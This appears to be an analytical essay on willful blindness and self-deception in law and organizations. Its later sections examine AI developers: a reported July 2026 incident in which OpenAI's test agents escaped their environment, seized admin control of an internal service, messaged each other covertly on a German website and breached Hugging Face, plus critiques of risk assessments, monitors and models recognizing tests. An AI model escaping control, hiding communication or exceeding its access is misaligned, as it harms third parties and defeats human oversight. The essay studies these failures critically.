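A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. That standard is closer to recklessness. Nearly every manufacturer knows of some risk that its product infringes a patent, so if awareness of a risk were enough, the requirement of knowledge would mean very little. The table applies the Court's test to drivers like Jewell.

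| Driver | What he thinks | What he does | Willfully blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willfully blind | There are very probably drugs in the trunk | Avoids opening it so that he won't find out | Yes |
| Reckless | There is a substantial risk of drugs | Drives on without trying to stay ignorant | No |
| Negligent | Nothing, though he should have seen the risk | Drives on | No |
| Self-deceived | There are no drugs, because he has talked himself out of his suspicion | Drives on | No |

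Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that someone can believe that infringement is highly probable and still conclude there is none. He also thought the evidence might have proved actual knowledge, which would have made the doctrine unnecessary.

The Court requires deliberate action, which leaves some doubt about whether willful blindness covers people who simply stop looking. Pentalpha took active steps to avoid knowing, but Jewell only failed to investigate an empty space. Sarch reads the requirement as including a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to find out, which would cover Jewell.

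### Self-deceivers who no longer suspect anything

Suppose a driver suspects that a car contains drugs, then tells himself that Ray has an honest face and that smugglers would never trust a stranger. By the time he crosses the border, he sincerely believes that the car is clean. He has treated the evidence worse than Jewell, who drew the right conclusion from it. But the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, forbids jurors to find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs. Jurors who believe this driver must therefore acquit him of any crime that requires knowledge.

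Lynch argues in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* that willful ignorance and self-deception are different states of mind, although philosophers often treat one as a kind of the other. His main example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer wrote that a friend had warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp, and that he asked no questions because he did not want to know what was happening there. Historians dispute how much Speer knew, but Lynch accepts his account for the sake of argument.

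On Lynch's analysis, a willfully ignorant person suspects, with good reason, a truth that he arguably ought to know. He could find out without unreasonable effort but avoids doing so because he doesn't want to know. He cannot already believe the truth, or he would not be ignorant, and he cannot disbelieve it, or he would have nothing to avoid. His suspicion may be exactly as strong as his evidence justifies, whereas a self-deceiver's confidence does not fit the evidence, usually because he has explained some of it away.

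Willful ignorance is intentional, and a person can be fully aware of it, whereas self-deception ends once a person becomes fully aware of it. Lynch therefore considers willful ignorance generally more blameworthy and compares the fault in self-deception to negligence.

But he accepts that willful ignorance can turn into self-deception, as it would have if Speer had decided that his friend was oversensitive or had seen only an isolated incident. The law judges the state of mind at the time of the crime, so a person can improve his legal position by fully deceiving himself. In practice this may not help him much, because jurors are likely to doubt a convenient belief that goes against strong evidence.

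The doctrine would also not cover many of the people involved in disasters like Challenger. NASA's managers did not avoid the evidence of damage to the O-rings; they looked at it and explained it away. During Columbia's last flight, managers passed up the chance to photograph the wing, but they seem to have thought fatal damage was unlikely.

### When ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge

Sarch imagines the head of a car company who correctly suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. Courts would treat him as if he knew, on the theory that he is as culpable as someone who did.

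Sarch tests that theory by comparing two people who are alike except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. Comparing the ignorant person with the least blameworthy person who could be guilty of the same crime would be too weak a test. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud she knows about may deserve very little blame. If being as blameworthy as she is were enough, a slightly careless accountant could count as knowing about a client's fraud.

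According to *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch thinks that willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only when it involves a culpable breach of a duty to reasonably inform oneself. Unlike the car executive, a driver who leaves the trunk shut because smugglers have threatened to kill anyone who opens it has an excuse for not looking, even if he has none for driving.

Sarch keeps the suspicion requirement, though the philosopher Jan Willem Wieland thinks people can be willfully ignorant without suspecting anything. Someone who suspects a crime and goes ahead is at least reckless, so treating him as knowing raises his guilt by one step. Someone who suspects nothing is at most negligent. Sarch would let courts treat some of these people as reckless, but not as knowing, if their unawareness was motivated. That would cover some self-deceivers, and it seems fairer than treating them as knowing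 or ignoring how they became so sure that nothing was wrong.

### What a bank knows

Richard Bowen knew that most of the mortgages his group handled at Citigroup were defective, but other people dealt with the investors who bought them. Whether the bank knew it was selling bad loans depends on how courts attribute knowledge to a company.

Under the usual rule, *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. To convict a company, prosecutors must normally find one employee who met every element of the crime, including the required state of mind. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which no single employee does. One employee certifies to the government that a contractor has no conflict of interest, while another knows of a conflict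 but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but no employee has knowingly made one.

Under the doctrine of *collective knowledge*, a court adds up what all the employees know and attributes the total to the company. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks, each for less than that amount, and left with more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

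The judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The crime also had to be willful, so the jury needed to find either that an employee had willfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

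The bank argued on appeal that jurors could have convicted it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, answered that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee put it together.

The head tellers knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the reporting rule, so the bank's problem was not really that its knowledge was scattered. A teller testified that one of them had once decided not to report him because he was "a good customer." Employees guessed he was a bookmaker and suspected he was dodging the rule. The bank gained his business by leaving him alone, but these employees seem to have held no false belief about him, so this looks like indifference rather than self-deception.

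### Why courts have limited collective knowledge

Combining facts is easier to justify than combining intentions. If one employee knows that a form is false and another knows that the company filed it, the company arguably knows both facts, but that doesn't mean anyone intended to deceive the government. In a 1990 case involving a bank, a federal court accepted collective knowledge but said that specific intent could not be combined in the same way. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in a civil fraud case and refused to find guilty knowledge by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have met.

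In 2015, a judge seemed to extend the doctrine when he let stand an indictment of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric that was based on the conduct of its employees as a group. But in 2016 he told the trial jury that it could find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

Scholars do not quite agree on how widely courts accept the collective knowledge doctrine. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* says that most federal appeals courts have adopted it but rarely apply it, while *Functional Corporate Knowledge* says that most simply use *respondeat superior*. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis criticizes both rules. A company wins whenever its knowledge is dispersed if prosecutors must find one fully informed employee, but it may seem to know too much if they can add up everything its employees know.

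The Justice Department has also moved away from the collective knowledge doctrine. In June 2025 the head of its Criminal Division said foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct instead of collective knowledge. That December, he and the deputy attorney general said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual. Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm, welcome the change as good for companies but think it may make little practical difference, because courts had already kept the doctrine narrow.

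They also warn companies against deliberately keeping employees apart, since courts are reluctant to let a company benefit from doing so. Sarch would likewise attribute knowledge to a company whose employees culpably kept others in the company ignorant. His approach fits self-deception better than adding up the facts does, because it depends on why the facts stayed apart.

### Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors

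Directors can also face lawsuits for ignoring danger, even if they have committed no crime. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they must make a good-faith effort to set up systems for reporting major risks, and must not ignore clear warnings in bad faith. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (2026), on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, sets out this duty, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after an earlier case. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) defines bad faith as a conscious failure to do one's duty, so carelessness is not enough for liability.

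After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the suit proceed. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) reports that she found two allegations sufficient: the board had no reporting system of its own for airplane safety, and it did not respond properly to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. The ruling did not establish what the directors had known, because a judge deciding whether a suit can proceed assumes the allegations are true. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

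Boeing reorganized its oversight after the crashes and created a board committee on aerospace safety, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane over Portland, Oregon. Shareholders sued again, alleging that directors and officers had ignored "dozens" of warnings. Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the case on August 13, 2026.

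According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the ruling means that a steady flow of reports about serious risks does not by itself show bad faith. A warning counts only if it clearly points to illegality or coming damage to the company, if directors consciously ignore it, and if it is closely related to the harm that followed. The shareholders also argued that Boeing had set production targets it could not safely meet. The judge answered that Boeing had adjusted or delayed its targets as conditions changed, which suggested good faith.

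The requirement of a close connection sensibly guards against hindsight, because after an accident a large manufacturer always has some report on file that looks like a prediction of it. But a close connection can be hard to find when the fault is a habit of dismissing warnings. Erosion of a rubber seal is not a warning about loose foam, although NASA explained both away similarly. The requirement of conscious disregard also protects a director who reads a warning and sincerely but wrongly persuades himself that the problem is harmless.

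Other recent cases show that suits of this kind can still go forward. In 2025 the Delaware court allowed a claim over how long the board of the bank Regions took to end illegal overdraft practices, according to *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. The court also allowed claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer of the drug company Teligent, who had allegedly kept known regulatory problems from the board, Mondaq reports. The first Caremark case to reach trial, against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, finished its hearings in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

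### Whether it pays a company not to look

An internal investigation can create evidence against the company that carries it out. After the Bank of New England looked into McDonough's withdrawals, an internal memo concluded that whoever managed the branch must have known something strange was going on. The appeals court quoted the memo when it upheld the bank's conviction. It also relied on an earlier memo in which the bank, to comply with the law, had told branches to report such transactions.

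A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could discourage a company from checking a product. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the product is dangerous. If it is, and the company never looks, lawsuits will cost $50 million, so the expected cost of not looking is

0.1 × 50 = $5 million.

An investigation costs $1 million. If it finds the danger, a repair costs $10 million and prevents most injuries. Some people get hurt before the repair reaches them, and their lawsuits cost $40 million because the written finding proves that the company knew. The expected cost of looking is then

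1 + 0.1 × (10 + 40) = $6 million.

If nobody could use the finding in court, those last lawsuits might cost only $10 million. Looking would then cost $3 million, so the company would investigate.

The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to remove the advantage of not looking. If courts treated the company as knowing, and this raised the cost of its lawsuits from $50 million to $100 million, not looking would have an expected cost of $10 million and the company would investigate. But a company that puts the danger at 10 percent does not believe it highly probable, as the first part of the Supreme Court's test requires. The doctrine works best on people who are already nearly sure, and does little to encourage an early check on a remote danger.

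Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes changing the rules for civil lawsuits so that companies must rigorously investigate harms they have chosen not to learn about, especially those from chemicals. This duty would apply before anyone was nearly sure of the harm. Courts would still have to decide how much investigation is enough, since a company could spend without limit looking for dangers that do not exist.

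Delaware's rules, by contrast, encourage directors to keep records. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the first Boeing decision that boards should document their oversight in a form they can give to shareholders. The second decision made keeping such records safer because it did not treat Boeing's many internal reports as proof of bad faith. But a board can record many safety discussions and still explain away every bad result, so good records do not show that directors judged the evidence fairly.

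It is hard to measure how often companies avoid investigating for legal reasons, because a failure to investigate leaves few traces. But the incentive exists, and the Justice Department's retreat from the collective knowledge doctrine may strengthen it. A company whose employees each know one harmless-looking fact may now be safer from prosecution than a company that has combined the same facts in a memo, unless prosecutors can show that the first company kept them apart on purpose.

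## Warnings inside OpenAI before the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks. Different people saw different signs, so the case raises a question courts have struggled with, which is whether a company knows what its employees know separately. It also raises the question of why nobody stopped the tests.

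### Seven weeks of warnings

Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI itself, which published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanged messages with other agents, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking skill | The responders and on-call staff, who advised that the test did not need to stop |
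| July 5 | After an outage, staff opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | The incident responders and their leaders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The staff running them |
| July 11–13 | The models broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face the next day | Security staff, then executives |
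| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI writes that the agents' message board, and the significance of their communicating at all, were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. But the technical report that OpenAI published the same day describes responders identifying the message board on June 27. Either that finding did not reach the leaders in the next eight days, or it reached them in a form that made it sound unimportant. The leaders took the compromised service offline, closed the gaps they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw, and the tests were running again two days later.

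Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The people who asked almost certainly did not suspect OpenAI's own models. Their inquiry is strong evidence against a cover-up at that stage, much as the OceanGate chief executive's presence on the last dive is evidence that he did not expect the hull to fail.

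### Two employees who wrote to executives

The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Business Standard also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

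The newspaper viewed the emails, so the account of that exchange does not depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the workers, who did not have permission to speak publicly. Employees also described a wider pattern of neglecting security, though people whose warning came true have some reason to remember events that way.

The executives replied to the warning and overruled it, so they did not quite ignore it. Organizational silence, which kept so much from Nokia's top managers, does not explain this part of the story. OpenAI had a written policy that asks staff to raise AI safety concerns the company is not addressing, and these two employees had done so.

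Their warning was also specific. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with AI coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

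Hindsight affects this evidence too. Executives at a large AI company probably receive warnings about many dangers, and outsiders do not know how many of the other warnings proved unfounded.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

In the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." In the technical report, it says they "could have," which, unlike "should have," does not admit a mistake. The appeal to hindsight is strongest for the June 27 alert, which came from a test of how well models can hack. A responder would expect roughly that kind of suspicious activity during such a test.

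Several of the company's other actions count in its favor. It published a dated record of its own missed warnings within about five weeks of disclosing its role. It paused reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had also delayed its next model, Astra.

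New rules will specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff continued the test because they did not think the alert required them to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's managers failed to do on the eve of the Challenger launch.

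OpenAI released Astra on September 3. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked why it had released a model it had described as "less monitorable." OpenAI openly acknowledged this weakness, so it is unlikely to have deceived itself about it.

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to work there for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment for the assessment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

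They studied the models' behavior between June 26 and July 13, mostly in the last week. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Their work therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what.

Critics thought the terms were too narrow even for studying the models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who compared the review to a plane crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they investigate. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes and acknowledges that a full one could take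 weeks or months.

### The German website

Other researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on a little-used German website for programmers since May, and had made more than 15,000 edits there. Seetharaman and Satter, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters on September 4 that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept quiet. Four people told them that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation.

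OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation. It said the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. It later added that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own framework, Nolan reports. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the website from OpenAI, but would not say when.

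The agents' activity on the website stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI. Blumenthal writes that, according to the researchers, the company seems to have found out about the website by June and cut off access. If so, some employees knew before the July tests that agents were communicating where they should not. But the visits do not show what the visitors understood or whom they told.

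Blumenthal also cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while." The remark makes it harder to believe that the July breach surprised everyone, though it does not show how serious the earlier incidents were.

Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a Senate investigation. The attorneys general of Alabama and California have subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

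### Did the information fail to travel?

Poor information flow best explains the July 5 response. The late-May team and the June 27 responders each knew part of what was happening, and OpenAI says the leaders in July lacked the full picture. The company adds that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, so recognizing it could require several specialist teams. This closely resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. A lack of any procedure does not explain the response, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on detecting and triaging safety incidents.

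This explanation does not cover the executives who received the emails. It is also somewhat weak for June 27, when the news only had to pass from one group of incident responders to their leaders.

The June 27 incident file, together with a list of everyone who opened it before July 7, would settle the question. The late-May team's messages would show whom it told. Blumenthal has asked when the board's safety committee learned of the breaches, and the answer would show how far up the news went. How quickly the models' best scores on the same tests reached executives would also be useful to know. If good scores arrived within hours and warnings took weeks, the reporting channels were probably working.

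### Did OpenAI knowingly trade safety for speed?

The best evidence that OpenAI deceived itself is that its executives read a warning about monitoring and replied with a schedule. OpenAI also resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of one of its services.

The company has a good reason to turn some safeguards off during such tests, because it wants to measure everything a model can do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a program that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff need not lower the model's score.

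The executives took a knowing gamble only if they had a roughly correct view of the danger. The reply shows that they cared about speed, but it doesn't show how likely they thought an escape was. If they thought it very unlikely, they were mistaken about the risk rather than willing to run it.

The full email exchange might settle this, especially if it includes an estimate of the risk or of the cost of monitoring. Representative Greg Casar (2026) has asked about another kind of record. His letter cites reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document. If someone who had read the employees' warning ordered a monitor switched off to save time, that order would be strong evidence of a gamble.

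### Was it an honest misreading?

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. Staff who had never seen such an attack could easily mistake its early stages for something familiar. On July 5, they treated the problem as a software flaw and repaired it competently, but the models that had found it could look for another, and they found one within days.

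Agents had crossed their boundaries in May, in June and again in early July. Each time, it became harder to excuse the behavior as new, although no one person may have known of all three occasions.

The most useful record here would be the reasons the on-call staff wrote down on June 27 for letting the test continue. The number of similar alerts that month also matters. Letting the test run was a reasonable decision that turned out badly if two hundred such alerts had proved harmless, but it was much harder to justify if there had been only three.

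### Was it self-deception?

This was self-deception only if the people who let the tests continue believed, despite evidence they had, that the agents were safely contained, and believed it because they wanted to keep to the schedule. The motive is plain from the executives' reply. The tests also continued or soon resumed after every warning, and on July 7 fixing one fault was apparently reason enough to carry on. NASA treated its eroded O-rings in much the same way.

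Even so, the case for self-deception is incomplete. Organizations continue what they are doing when nobody decides otherwise, and the hidden-profile experiments show that people cling to an early judgment even when they have no stake in it. Evidence of a double standard is missing, though the approval to resume testing on July 7 might provide it. If that approval required only a repaired server, while stopping the test on June 27 would have required proof of danger, OpenAI was applying the weaker standard to the conclusion that suited its schedule. Private messages from that week would then have to show that the people involved sincerely believed the agents were contained.

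On the evidence so far, the responders of June and July probably misread something new, and poor information flow made the mistake easier. The executives are harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows what they believed about the danger. They were the operative members for monitoring, and they had both a specific warning and a motive to discount it.

If the alleged resistance to a wider investigation happened, it would be closer to willful ignorance. It could also have been ordinary legal caution, since written findings can be used against a company in court, and a lawyer can advise against investigating without having any view about what an investigation would find. Legal advice is usually confidential, so this may be the last part of the story to become public.

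## Testing AI developers' risk assessments for self-deception

The beliefs of OpenAI's executives may stay private, but AI developers also publish judgments of how dangerous their models are. Outsiders can examine these judgments before anyone knows whether they were right, so hindsight bias is less of a problem than it is after a disaster. But self-deception requires a false belief, and nobody can yet show that a developer's confidence in its latest model is misplaced. For now, outsiders can only check whether the developer handles evidence in a way that favors the answer it wants.

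### From a threshold to a release

An assessment begins with a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

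The wish to release a model can bias every step of its risk assessment, even if no one lies. If the company words a threshold vaguely, it can decide later what counts as crossing it. Its testers may choose easy tests, or stop too early in trying to get the model's best performance. When they interpret the results, they may demand stronger evidence of danger than of safety. The executives who decide whether to release the model know the launch date and what their rivals are doing, which may sway them. Finally, whoever writes the public account chooses which doubts go in the summary and which go in an appendix, as happened with the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq.

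Even an unbiased test of a model can miss a danger, because the model is only one part of a system. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on how all the parts interact, including the people. In an example Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a gap in its safeguards left 133 million chats without its biology filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters could not block anything in those chats, however well they performed in tests.

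### How repeating a test can make it lenient

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, so that one dangerous model in ten passes. The test also wrongly fails a safe model 20 percent of the time. When a model fails, the staff suspect a fault in the test, fix something and run it again, up to three times in all. They accept the first pass. A dangerous model is now stopped only if the test catches it three times in a row, so if the runs are independent, it passes with probability

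1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27.

| Procedure | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 20% |
| Up to three runs, accepting the first pass | 27% | 0.8% |
| Always three runs, and the majority decides | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The staff have a legitimate reason to retest, since it nearly eliminates false alarms, but they do it only after bad news. If they always ran the test three times and went with the majority result, both false alarms and missed dangers would become rarer.

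The public would see only that the model had passed, not how it was tested. If one model in five is dangerous, about 3 percent of the models that pass a single run are dangerous, compared with about 6 percent of those that pass under the lenient procedure.

Runs of a real test may not be independent. If a dangerous model passes because it recognizes the test and behaves well, it will probably pass every time. Retesting then does no extra harm, but three passes are no more reassuring than one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

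### Five checks and their innocent explanations

Five checks can help to detect a bias like this from outside. Each possible sign of self-deception also has an innocent explanation.

| Check | Possible sign of self-deception | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer examine passes as hard as failures? | Staff look for faults in a test only after a bad result | Failures are rarer and deserve a closer look |
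| Do thresholds move as models near them? | The definition of danger narrows just before a model would meet it | A vague threshold shows its faults only when a model gets close |
| Does the developer score its past predictions? | Failed forecasts drop out of later reports | Tests change, and catastrophes are too rare to score |
| Do the staff believe the published conclusion? | Many privately think the danger is greater | The most worried employees are the likeliest to talk to reporters |
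| Do outsiders reach it from the same data? | Reviewers with full access are less reassured | Reviewers may define the terms differently |

The innocent explanations become less convincing if several checks point toward release and none points the other way.

### Mythos 5.2 and biology

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

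*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the test results behind this judgment. Sixteen people used the model on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 used it on a task about rare earths. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

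Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. In these results, the estimated time saved nearly doubled while the feasibility scores stayed low. If a company has not said beforehand which measure counts, it can rely on whichever one is reassuring without noticing that it has made a choice.

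Anthropic could reasonably reply that the ability to replace a scarce expert is too complicated to reduce to one number. It could still say in advance what result would change its mind, such as two teams scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility.

The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools, not necessarily the model. Such problems make a model look less capable than it is. If the result had been alarming, staff would probably have fixed comparable problems and repeated the exercise. Whether they do the same after a reassuring result directly tests the first check. Outsiders can ask this only because Anthropic reported the problems.

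The company loosened its biology filters that summer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that it cut blocked requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This may well have been right, since blocking harmless biology does real harm. But false alarms are easier to notice than missed threats. A student who cannot get help with homework complains the same day, whereas a filter that misses a dangerous request may leave no trace for years. A team that learns honestly from its feedback will therefore tend to loosen its filters, even if nobody wants them to be weak.

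### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and requires regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility.

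Flexible rules are useful when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. They also make self-deception easier, because a company that can adjust its rules does not have to notice that it is breaking them. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four versions published between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. The number of revisions is weak evidence of self-deception, because some were minor and at least one made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

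The biology threshold is a harder case. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. The Next Web reports that the threshold for novel weapons had once covered AI that could "significantly help" such people. By August it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the new threshold, but it acknowledged that they might provide significant uplift, so on a plain reading they may well have met the old one.

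The best defense of the new wording is that the old wording was too vague. A good textbook significantly helps a biologist, and a threshold that a textbook could cross would be useless. If expertise is what limits attackers, the threshold should measure whether a model replaces that expertise. The timing still counts against Anthropic, because it narrowed the definition when its models were close to the old threshold, though the vagueness had been just as easy to see years earlier. But Anthropic told readers enough to apply the old wording themselves. It also kept the previous Fable's biology safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September, so it did not use staying below CB-2 as a reason to drop them.

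### Scoring the predictions

One year without a catastrophe can't show whether a developer was right to call one unlikely. It is easier to check smaller predictions, such as how much time the next model will save an expert or whether staff will find a way around a filter within a month. If a developer gives each of 20 bad outcomes a 5 percent chance and those estimates are accurate, about one should happen. If the outcomes are also independent, the chance of four or more is 1.6 percent, so four would be good evidence of overconfidence.

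Anthropic has made at least one of its risk judgments less favorable. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" after several incidents. NASA, by contrast, kept finding reasons to accept damage to the shuttle's seals that was worse than it had predicted. But a single one-step revision is far from a scoring system, and "low" is vague enough that a developer could keep using it after many incidents.

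### What outsiders concluded

The most informative outside review concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and a lot of other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

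Both sides may have nearly the same estimate. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz cites METR's later estimate of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3. Someone whose best estimate is 1.9, and who thinks 3 is possible, should be far from sure that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic's clearest tests had also reached their maximum scores, which left more to judgment. Mowshowitz objected strongly when the company decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research either.

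Outside reviews are limited by what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, so the reviewers could find bad arguments in it but not facts it left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It removed nothing, and in response to its feedback the reviewers made only minor changes to wording, clarified some points and improved their methodology. After reviewing an earlier Risk Report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and recommended that readers use the original. Having both versions lets readers compare what the reviewers first saw with what the company later decided to publish.

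Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment section, but Claude is not an outside reviewer because Anthropic trained it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review when The Next Web wrote about the report.

### What employees believe

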